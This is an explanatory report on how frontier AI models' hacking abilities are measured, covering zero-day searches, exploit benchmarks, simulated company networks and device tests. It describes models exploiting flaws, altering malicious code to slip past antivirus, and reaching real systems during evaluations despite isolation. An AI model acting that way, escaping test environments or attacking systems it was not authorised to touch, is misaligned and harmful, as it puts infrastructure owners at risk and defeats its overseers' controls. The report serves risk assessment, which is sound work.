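By April 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview was too good for most of its existing tests, so its researchers turned to flaws nobody had reported. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report if the check confirmed the guess. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers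 ran many copies of the model and assigned each one a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviewed each report and discarded the trivial ones.

Mythos Preview could reportedly find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. In FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, it built an exploit that gave full control of the machine to someone with no account on it. The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

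The OpenBSD flaw was easy to miss because it involved two mistakes and a condition that looks impossible to meet. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start, which was harmless by itself. A second mistake could make the code delete the only entry on the list and then try to attach a new one with nothing left to attach it to. This could happen only if one number was both lower than a certain value and higher than another, larger one. Both conditions can be met because computers store these numbers in a fixed space, so they wrap round like the mileage on an old car. An attacker who chose a start about two billion away from the real one could meet both and crash the machine remotely.

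Finding the flaw took about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, which cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the fairer price is the whole $20,000, or a few hundred dollars per finding. Both figures are low compared with the cost of months of a specialist's time.

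Not everything the model found was dangerous. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the memory set aside for them, but the researchers doubted that anyone could turn it into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but failed to exploit it.

In a broader trial, the team ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points, places where outside data enters a program, in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five grades of severity and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6 reached the third grade once and went no higher. Ten takeovers from about 7,000 entry points is a low rate, but an attacker may need only one, and the models tried each entry point only once.

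#### How far outsiders could check

Anthropic confirmed most of these flaws with AddressSanitizer, a tool that watches a running program and reports when it touches memory it shouldn't. Errors the tool reports are real, and the researchers had not seen a false alarm. Its reports are therefore much stronger evidence than a model's own claim to have found a flaw.

However, the tool works only for memory errors, which made up most of the flaws that the researchers described in detail. In the case of Log4Shell, which was not a memory error, the program ran as written, but nobody had thought through the consequences. The imaginary gateway that skips its password check has the same kind of flaw. Confirming such flaws takes more judgement, because somebody has to decide what the program was supposed to do.

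Rating a flaw's severity also takes judgement. The model rated each flaw, and security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports. Their ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this held for the remaining reports, they had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The sample gives only moderate support for that, because Anthropic sent the flaws that seemed most severe to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not typical of the full set.

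Almost nobody outside Anthropic could check the total in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. Each is a short code that anyone with the report can compute but that reveals nothing about its contents. When a report appears, readers can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written that exact text by April. A matching code does not show that the flaw is real or serious, and readers had to wait up to 135 days after Anthropic notified the maker to find that out.

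### The Firefox search

Firefox is a better-documented case because its maker, Mozilla, examined the reports itself. Anthropic's researchers searched Firefox for bugs with Opus 4.6, and Mozilla published its account in March 2026 as *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. Carlini and colleagues say they sent 112 bugs, all of which turned out to be real. Attackers can't exploit every real bug, so this count mainly shows that the model's reports were reliable. Mozilla later reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 271 vulnerabilities in the browser, according to Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*.

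The researchers then asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the counterpart of V8, into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. The 181 successes came from attempts on a limited set of flaws, so they are not 181 separate ways into Firefox. The exploits also ran in a stripped-down program containing the engine but not the rest of the browser, so an attacker on the internet would still have to get past Firefox's other defences.

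People disagree about whether this progress was sudden. Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that it was not. He pointed out that an AI agent found a flaw in the SQLite database in 2024, that the CyberGym researchers found new flaws in 2025, and that Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that August. He seems to be right about finding flaws, which is all these examples cover, but exploitation seems to have improved more suddenly. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws in Firefox but could hardly exploit any of them, while its successor could exploit them routinely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploiting weaknesses.

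### Scaffold, budget and attempts

GPT-5.5's results show how much performance depends on elicitation. With the standard scaffold that ExploitBench gives every model, GPT-5.5 used one flaw to take control of V8 but did not get as far as running its own code. With OpenAI's own coding tool as the scaffold, it completed the exploit. On one of AISI's six longest tasks, it failed at least one attempt under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but succeeded on every attempt once the testers removed the limit.

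The token limit can greatly affect a model's measured capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model by its time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in expert working time, that it completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million. AISI estimated that the same increase raised the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to fourteen.

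An attacker could easily afford a budget of 50 million tokens. Runs with that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. Running hundreds of tasks several times each gives evaluators a reason to stop early that a criminal with one target may not have.

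The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $10. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, in 20 attempts and about 95% in 60, so reporting only the 5% average can make the model seem less dangerous than it is. The expected cost per success is $10 divided by 0.05, or $200, and Irregular has proposed using this figure to measure whether an attack is worthwhile for an attacker. Assuming independence overstates the model's chances when its failures have a common cause. For example, a model that doesn't understand a piece of code may fail in all 60 attempts.

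A larger token budget does not always improve a model's score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing on the Cybench test from a substantially larger budget. Older models often got stuck early and spent the extra tokens repeating themselves. Newer models recover from mistakes more often, so a fixed limit understates their ability more and distorts the measured rate of progress. AISI found that progress over the past year looked about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators publish a curve of scores across budgets and compare models at equal budgets.

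### Memorised answers and full marks

Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four past competitions, was for a time the standard public test of this kind. Competitors often post their solutions online, where developers collect training data. A model that has seen a solution in training may reproduce it without being able to solve a similar new task. Evaluators call this contamination, and Irregular notes that some older models are marked down for it in Cybench's published results.

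Evaluators have several ways to avoid tasks that were in a model's training data. AISI and Irregular keep their tasks private, so outsiders can't inspect them. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in live competitions, where the puzzles were new to everyone. In one of the year's hardest, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The thefts became public only after the models' training data ended. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model.

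Searching for zero-days best avoids the problem, because flaws that nobody knew about cannot have been in the training data. But such a search is hard to repeat, because once the makers fix the flaws, the next model is tested on different software. A drop from 500 flaws found one year to 400 the next would therefore not mean that models had got worse.

The second way a test can fail is saturation, when the best models all score at or near the maximum. Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. By April 2026, according to a summary of *Cybench* results, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had perfect scores on the 35 tasks that Anthropic runs. On Cybench alone, they would have looked equally capable, but Opus 4.6 produced 2 exploits for Firefox and Mythos Preview produced 181. Epoch AI found that near-saturated tests had similarly hidden the gap between Mythos Preview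 and GPT-5.5 in exploit development.

AISI had the same difficulty with its own tasks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved, on every attempt, all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. It therefore kept the limit so that it could still compare models, knowing that this understates what they can do.

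Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had scored 100% on it. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also tested the model on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and it scored 39.0% there and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The drop on the rebuilt version may mean that Astra had learned something about the older flaws in training, or that the newer ones are harder to exploit. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which. The lower score is probably the better guide to how Astra would perform on new flaws.

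An old test is still useful for some purposes. ExploitBench separates open-weight models from one another and from the leading models, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on it than Claude Opus 5. A perfect score also shows the minimum a model can do, but not how much more it can do, which is usually what a developer or government wants to know about the strongest models.

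### From a flaw to a failure of infrastructure

These tests best cover browsers, operating systems and shared libraries, which government and private systems both use. The criminals needed 60 days to find and exploit a way into the utility, and a model like Mythos Preview could plausibly make that stage much shorter. The tests are much weaker evidence about how a model would affect the rest of the attack.

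The attacker first has to reach the flawed program. In a test, the model already has access to it, but at the utility, somebody has to open the attacker's web page, or the vulnerable device has to accept connections from the internet. Even reaching the highest tier of ExploitBench gives the attacker control of roughly one browser tab. Getting from there to the rest of the computer usually takes another flaw, and reaching the pump controls takes several more steps.

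Staying undetected is a separate skill that few tests measure. In Irregular's tests, which do measure it, Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score was 52%, against 51% for the older model. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model that has become better at breaking in has also become better at hiding. The need to avoid detection also limits what an attacker gains from repeated attempts, because a thousand failed attempts against a live gateway may well alert its owner, while failures on a downloaded copy of a program stay private.

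Finally, none of these tests requires a model to cause a disruption that matters. Retrieving a flag, which is a string in a file, or running code in V8 does not show that a model could stop a pump, for example. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He has an interest in selling better tests, but his criticism fits the ones described here. Irregular's newer FrontierCyber suite is closer to real conditions because it uses current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets in that suite.

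## Tests in simulated company networks

An attacker who has broken into one machine still has to reach the machines that matter. Evaluators test this part of an attack in a cyber range, a simulated network where people or models practise attacks and evaluators measure how far they get.

Suppose the criminals have passed the water utility's gateway and control one office computer. A model working from that computer first has to find out which other machines exist and decide which are worth attacking, whereas in a capture-the-flag task it is given the program that contains the flaw. It might find a password in an old file, try it on three servers and get into one, then find that this server can reach the billing database, which the office computer could not. Security specialists call moving between machines in this way lateral movement. The model also has to keep track of what it found hours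 earlier, because a password that failed on one machine may work on another.

Something usually goes wrong in a long attack, so the ability to recover matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 95% chance of success each time it tries one of 32 steps, and that every try is independent. If any failure ended the attack, the model would finish 0.95³², or about 19%, of its attempts. If it could notice each failure and retry the step once, its chance per step would rise to 99.75%, and it would finish about 92%. A model can therefore improve greatly on a range by recovering from errors, without learning any new hacking technique.

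Evaluators try to isolate their test environments, but this doesn't always work. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

### The Last Ones

UK AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four subnets (sections with limited connections between them). UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not measure whether it could break in from outside. It has to scout the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse engineer a program. Its final goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database.

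The scaffold is a simple loop in which the model reasons, runs a command, reads the result and repeats. It uses Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with standard hacking tools. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can process at once, so the scaffold condenses earlier work as the run goes on.

Counting only completed attacks would have given every model before April 2026 a score of zero, so AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes and plots the average against the number of tokens used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used the same runs but grouped the steps into nine milestones and gave credit for each one reached. Both methods distinguish a model that fails immediately from one that fails near the end. But the steps are not equally hard, so a model that completes 16 of them has not necessarily done half the work.

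Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps of the attack on average and never finished it. Two months later, AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average.

Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, for a total of 220, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 did, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the runs it finished. One plausible explanation is that a few hard steps in the middle of the attack stop most attempts, and a model that gets past them has a good chance of reaching the end.

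GPT-5.5 also completed the range in 3 of 10 runs. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed the range in 6 of 10 runs and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial systems. An assessment can therefore go out of date without the developer announcing a new model.

AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview results that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. The range had no defensive software and nobody monitoring it, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. But Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

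### How much ten runs can show

Range runs are long and expensive, so evaluators usually do only about ten per model. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model with a true rate of 15% or 50% could easily succeed in three runs out of ten.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It contains every true rate that would make the observed count reasonably unsurprising. For s successes in n runs, with p = s/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

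(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The confidence interval formula in most introductory textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is misleading when a model succeeds every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 12 runs can't prove that the model never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 76% to 100%.

| Model on The Last Ones | Runs completed | 95% Wilson interval |
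|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

A model that would succeed a quarter of the time could still fail all ten runs, so a developer should not treat 0 of 10 as proof that a model is incapable. The two versions of Mythos Preview are also harder to tell apart than their 3 and 6 successes suggest. If both had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Counting the steps completed helps because it adds information from the failed runs.

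An attacker can also try more than once. With a 30% chance per run, the chance of at least one success in five independent runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. At the ends of the interval for 3 of 10, it would be about 44% and 99%. The 83% is the relevant figure for a criminal group that attacks five similar companies and doesn't care which one pays, though the risk to each company is still 30%.

More runs would narrow these intervals, but only for the network tested. Even after a thousand runs on The Last Ones, evaluators would be guessing at the model's success rate against a company with different software and a different network layout.

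### Zero Energy

AISI had expected that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models. It spent five months with the security company SpecterOps designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model can find its own way through a network in which nobody intentionally planted a route. It might therefore have had no way through, unlike The Last Ones, whose builders had arranged its flaws in a chain that provided one.

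The simulated company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate parts for office work, network management and research. Each part has its own Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who may log in to what. Administrators must use a dedicated computer for their most powerful accounts. The machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and each machine runs endpoint protection, which looks for and blocks malicious programs.

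The models started on a Kali Linux machine with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems. Their goal was to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research network. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows systems an intruder can often use it in place of the password. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received only this goal.

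In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both of OpenAI's newest models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

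GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median is a better guide to what an attack would cost, because an attacker can't count on getting the fastest run.

GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The interval for 11 successes in 11 runs is 74–100%. If AISI had counted the interrupted run as a failure, the interval would be 65–99%, and chance still could not plausibly explain the gap between this model and GPT-5.6 Sol.

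On earlier ranges, models could get far by recognising a known weakness and applying a known tool. To attack Zero Energy's hardened services, the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and on how network protocols and operating systems work internally. AISI had not seen models work this way on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected this range "to hold for a lot longer".

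Still, the change from no successes to complete success probably makes the improvement look more abrupt than it was. A single network may have one or two steps that decide the outcome, so a slightly stronger model can succeed every time where a slightly weaker one always failed. Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of scenarios that also require a model to plan an attack, adapt and recover from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. This is also a large improvement, but the older model could already complete some long attacks, and the newer one still failed at many.

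### The conditions behind the Zero Energy result

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the attack.

The models started from a better position than AISI had intended. The range's router was misconfigured, so a model could forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. This let it reach protected internal services, and the servers that check logins, straight from its own machine. AISI had meant it to take over the company's internet-facing machines first. The runs are therefore good evidence of what the models can do to hardened systems that they can already reach, but weak evidence that they could have got that far from the internet. Specialists spent months securing this network and still left a gap they hadn't noticed, so an ordinary company probably has several.

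Endpoint protection ran automatically during the attacks, but no security team, human or AI, was there to investigate alerts, disconnect machines or reset passwords. This is probably the most important limitation of the tests for a bank or a ministry with staff on duty at night. At the median pace, such a team would have had fifteen hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days to notice GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also did hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's evasion tests, which is another reason not to assume that the models would have stayed hidden. The limitation matters much less for the water utility, where an intruder has the whole weekend if the one part-time engineer goes home on Friday.

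Two technical conditions also favoured the models. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets, because these protections worked badly on simulated machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A company that installs updates promptly might have closed a route that the models used. But many organisations are more than two months behind on updates, so the test may be fairly realistic for them.

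The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins. It also had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a real company. These differences could make a real network harder or easier to attack. A cloud provider may detect an intrusion that a small company would miss, but real employees open malicious attachments and reuse passwords.

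Obtaining the administrator's hash was also a narrow goal. The hash would give an attacker control of the research network's Windows machines, but the models did not have to find the valuable research, copy it out unnoticed or keep their access for a month. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It noted that human guidance, a better scaffold or a larger budget could have improved the results.

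These test conditions limit what the results show, but the results are still serious. In April, the best model could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network. By November, two models could reliably take over a well-configured but unmonitored network if they could reach its internal services. Neither result shows how often a model would succeed against a company that actively defends its network.

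### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI uses the same ranges to estimate when abilities like these will be available to everyone. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, it looks for the earlier closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight model and counts the months between their releases.

The best open-weight model in AISI's July comparison was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On AISI's short tasks, it performed like Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on these two comparisons.

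A stall like this has at least two possible causes. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have the skill but fail to keep track of a long task. UK AISI could not tell which from the scores. The cause matters for predicting how the next model will perform, because developers are working hard on long tasks of every kind. If long tasks are the problem, a model that improves at long programming projects may get past step 11 without any training in hacking. AISI also treats the seven-month figure as the weaker of the two, since it had many short tasks but only a few ranges.

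Open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about seventy times for the price of one Opus run. However, DeepSeek's model did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated attempts are of little use if they all stop at the same step.

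Kimi K3 completed none of the exploits in ExploitBench in July, but its successor, K3.1 Pro, did much better on simulated networks. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, released K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

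One of the new ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine has real-time antivirus, and the builders disabled the weaker ways of logging in. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed Zero Energy.

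These samples are too small to show that the two models are equally good. The interval for 3 of 10 is 11–60% and the interval for 2 of 10 is 6–51%, so either model could be much better. Both models failed Zero Energy, so that test can't rank them either. The results show that an open-weight model can sometimes take over a network with basic protections, which matters more to a small organisation than the ranking does.

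Faisal reported in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) that a successful run with Kimi cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker with Kimi's success rate of three in ten would spend about $140 for each network taken over.

AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled but used Kimi as Moonshot offered it to customers, and Kimi did not refuse any task. Moonshot had said that it removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model might have been even stronger without this step, but it still matched a leading closed model from a few months earlier. Removing such data therefore does not seem to be a substitute for the controls that a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

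Kimi's weights were published in November, five months after the release of Mythos 5 in June. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. In July it was unclear whether open-weight models would soon match that spring's large jump, and on these ranges one now has. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September, an open-weight model would be able to solve Zero Energy between about January and April 2027. This estimate is extrapolated from a handful of models, and one unusually good or disappointing release could move it by months.

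### A range that anyone can run

AISI has not published its range, The Last Ones, so outside researchers can't repeat AISI's measurements on their own copy. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an open alternative built at Fudan University in Shanghai. The team published its simulated networks together with the software that runs the models and checks their results.

The benchmark has two parts. The first tests breaking in, with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Some of the vulnerabilities are real, including zero-days, and the researchers added others. The second tests what an attacker does once inside, with eight company-like networks containing 156 internal machines. Some machines have no useful flaw, so a model can waste time on them as a human intruder would.

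The researchers vary how much they tell the model. At the hardest level of the first part, it gets only the website's address. At the next level it also learns which pages are vulnerable, and at the easiest it learns what type of flaw each page has. In the second part, the hints progress from a single entry point to a map of the network and then to specific known flaws. Comparing the levels helps show whether a model failed to find a weakness or found it but could not use it.

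GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best of the six systems in the test. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside networks. With more concrete hints, its scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. Finding the weak page was therefore a large part of the difficulty on the web tasks, but the model still failed two-thirds of them with the hints. These percentages are not comparable with GPT-5.5's 3 of 10 on The Last Ones, where a run counted only if the model completed the whole attack.

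Some of the networks have defences that The Last Ones lacks, including antivirus and honeypots, which are decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to touch. Models sometimes altered their malicious code until it got past a machine's defences. They also set off honeypots, left warning signs that a defender could have followed, and performed inconsistently between runs. GPT-5.5 is several months older than the models that solved Zero Energy, so its failure rate is weak evidence about theirs. But the honeypots record a kind of mistake that AISI's count of completed steps on The Last Ones would miss, because that count doesn't penalise a model for touching a decoy.

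An open benchmark is also more exposed to contamination than a private one, and its flaws no longer count as zero-days once the software's makers learn of them. During their tests, Liu and colleagues saw models find flaws that were not part of the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, that let an attacker write files of their choice to the machine.

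## Tests on real devices, hardware and industrial control systems

An evaluator can copy and reset the ordinary computers in a simulated network at will. Testing a model on a physical device, such as a phone, a router or a pump controller, takes longer and costs more, and the model sometimes breaks the device.

### Why hardware needs its own tests

Manufacturers rarely publish the source code of their firmware, so a model attacking a device usually has to work from machine code, the instructions the processor runs. It also often can't see what happened inside the device when an attack failed. Mythos Preview had the source code when it searched OpenBSD for vulnerabilities, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would do against a closed-source controller.

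Flaws in devices also last longer. The water utility might keep a controller for twenty years and update it only a few times, because each update stops a pump. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, lists continuous operation, old equipment and short windows for testing among the constraints that AI security research often doesn't reflect.

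A test can itself do harm. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service, as Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Evaluators therefore need spare equipment or a simulation, which is probably one reason there are so few tests.

An attacker who wants to cause a physical effect in a plant needs to know which pump fills which tank, what pressure is normal, and what sets off an alarm. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this knowledge as the main barrier, and describes attackers who needed no exploit because they used the manufacturer's own configuration software. Several state-aligned groups collected such knowledge in 2025 by copying configuration and alarm files from industrial networks, according to a review by the security company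 Dragos, which Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* summarises.

A model may be able to supply some of the missing expertise. Security specialists interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that the effort of learning such specialised systems had long discouraged hackers, and that AI was reducing that effort. In the invented figures for the pump attack, reaching and understanding the controls took 80 of the 98 days, even with a model's help. An assessment that measured only the ability to break in would miss most of that work.

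### Phones, routers and databases

Evaluators who test models on real products have usually had to choose between realism and repeatability. Searching for zero-days in current software is realistic, but no two searches are alike. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* aims to provide both. It tests models on hosted software, databases, networks, and physical phones and routers, with their normal defences left on where the test setup allows. The evaluators don't plant flaws in these targets or tell the model where to look.

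Each task sets the target, the goal, and the model's starting position, including its tools, passwords and token budget. The model chooses how to reach the goal. In one phone task, the model controls an app with no special permissions and has to steal a file from the Downloads folder. Models surveyed the parts of the phone's system that could plausibly reach the file, picked a few candidates, and took their code apart to look for a flaw. In another task, the model can reach the phone only by text message, and one model tried to activate the phone's voice assistant with a message.

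To confirm success, Irregular hides a value that the model can learn only by reaching the goal, like the flag in a capture-the-flag task. It also gives partial credit. A phone's browser has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are installed, so the testers install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the phone's barriers, even if it never completes the task.

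The difficulty levels are forecasts. Someone who plants a flaw knows roughly how hard it is to find, but in these tests nobody knows in advance whether there is a way in. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely experts have examined the code, how many flaws were recently found in it, and how many steps an attack would probably need. For a device, it starts with the most similar piece of software, such as a browser if the attack arrives through a link, and adjusts the estimate for the device, the goal and the way in. It then groups the tasks into four bands, which are Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Easy tasks are similar to exploiting textbook flaws in small programs, and Elite tasks are similar to building new chains of exploits against hardened systems.

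| Predicted level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 tasks | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The difficulty levels did not predict these models' results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. Either some of the forecasts were wrong or the features that make a task hard for people matter less to a model. Irregular expects errors in individual forecasts and recommends judging a model across the whole suite. The rise from 34 to 86 solved tasks is therefore better evidence of progress than the 39% score on Hard tasks.

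The zero on Elite tasks shows that success against the hardest targets is rare at best, but not that it is impossible. If the percentages are shares of tasks solved, GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 solutions imply that there were about 195 or more tasks below the Elite level, which leaves at most about 30 Elite tasks. A model with a one-in-twenty chance of solving each Elite task would still fail all 30 about a fifth of the time.

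Irregular reports that Astra found a flaw in a widely used open-source database. The flaw let anyone who could connect to the server run commands on it, and it was in several release lines, including the latest. If the utility kept its billing records in such a database, an intruder on the office network could take them.

On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. This flaw is less serious because the attacker has to persuade the phone's owner to install the app and grant that permission. Astra also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would need another flaw to escape it.

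Irregular's report on Astra gives no separate scores for phones, routers and software, so a router maker can't use it to tell how exposed its products are. Scores are comparable only if the models are tested on the same version of the suite at about the same time, as these two were. A task gets easier once somebody publishes the flaw, and a software update can make it harder or impossible. Irregular plans to add embedded systems (small computers built into other equipment) and tasks in which the model must avoid setting off alarms.

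### Firmware in an industrial controller

In 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout tested whether Claude could adapt an existing exploit for one WAGO industrial controller to work on a similar one. The exploit used a flaw in the controllers' file-transfer program, which didn't check the length of a username. An overlong username could overwrite memory and make the controller run an attacker's code. The exploit relied on memory addresses that were different on the second controller. Claude had the old exploit, the second controller's firmware and the controller itself, but no source code.

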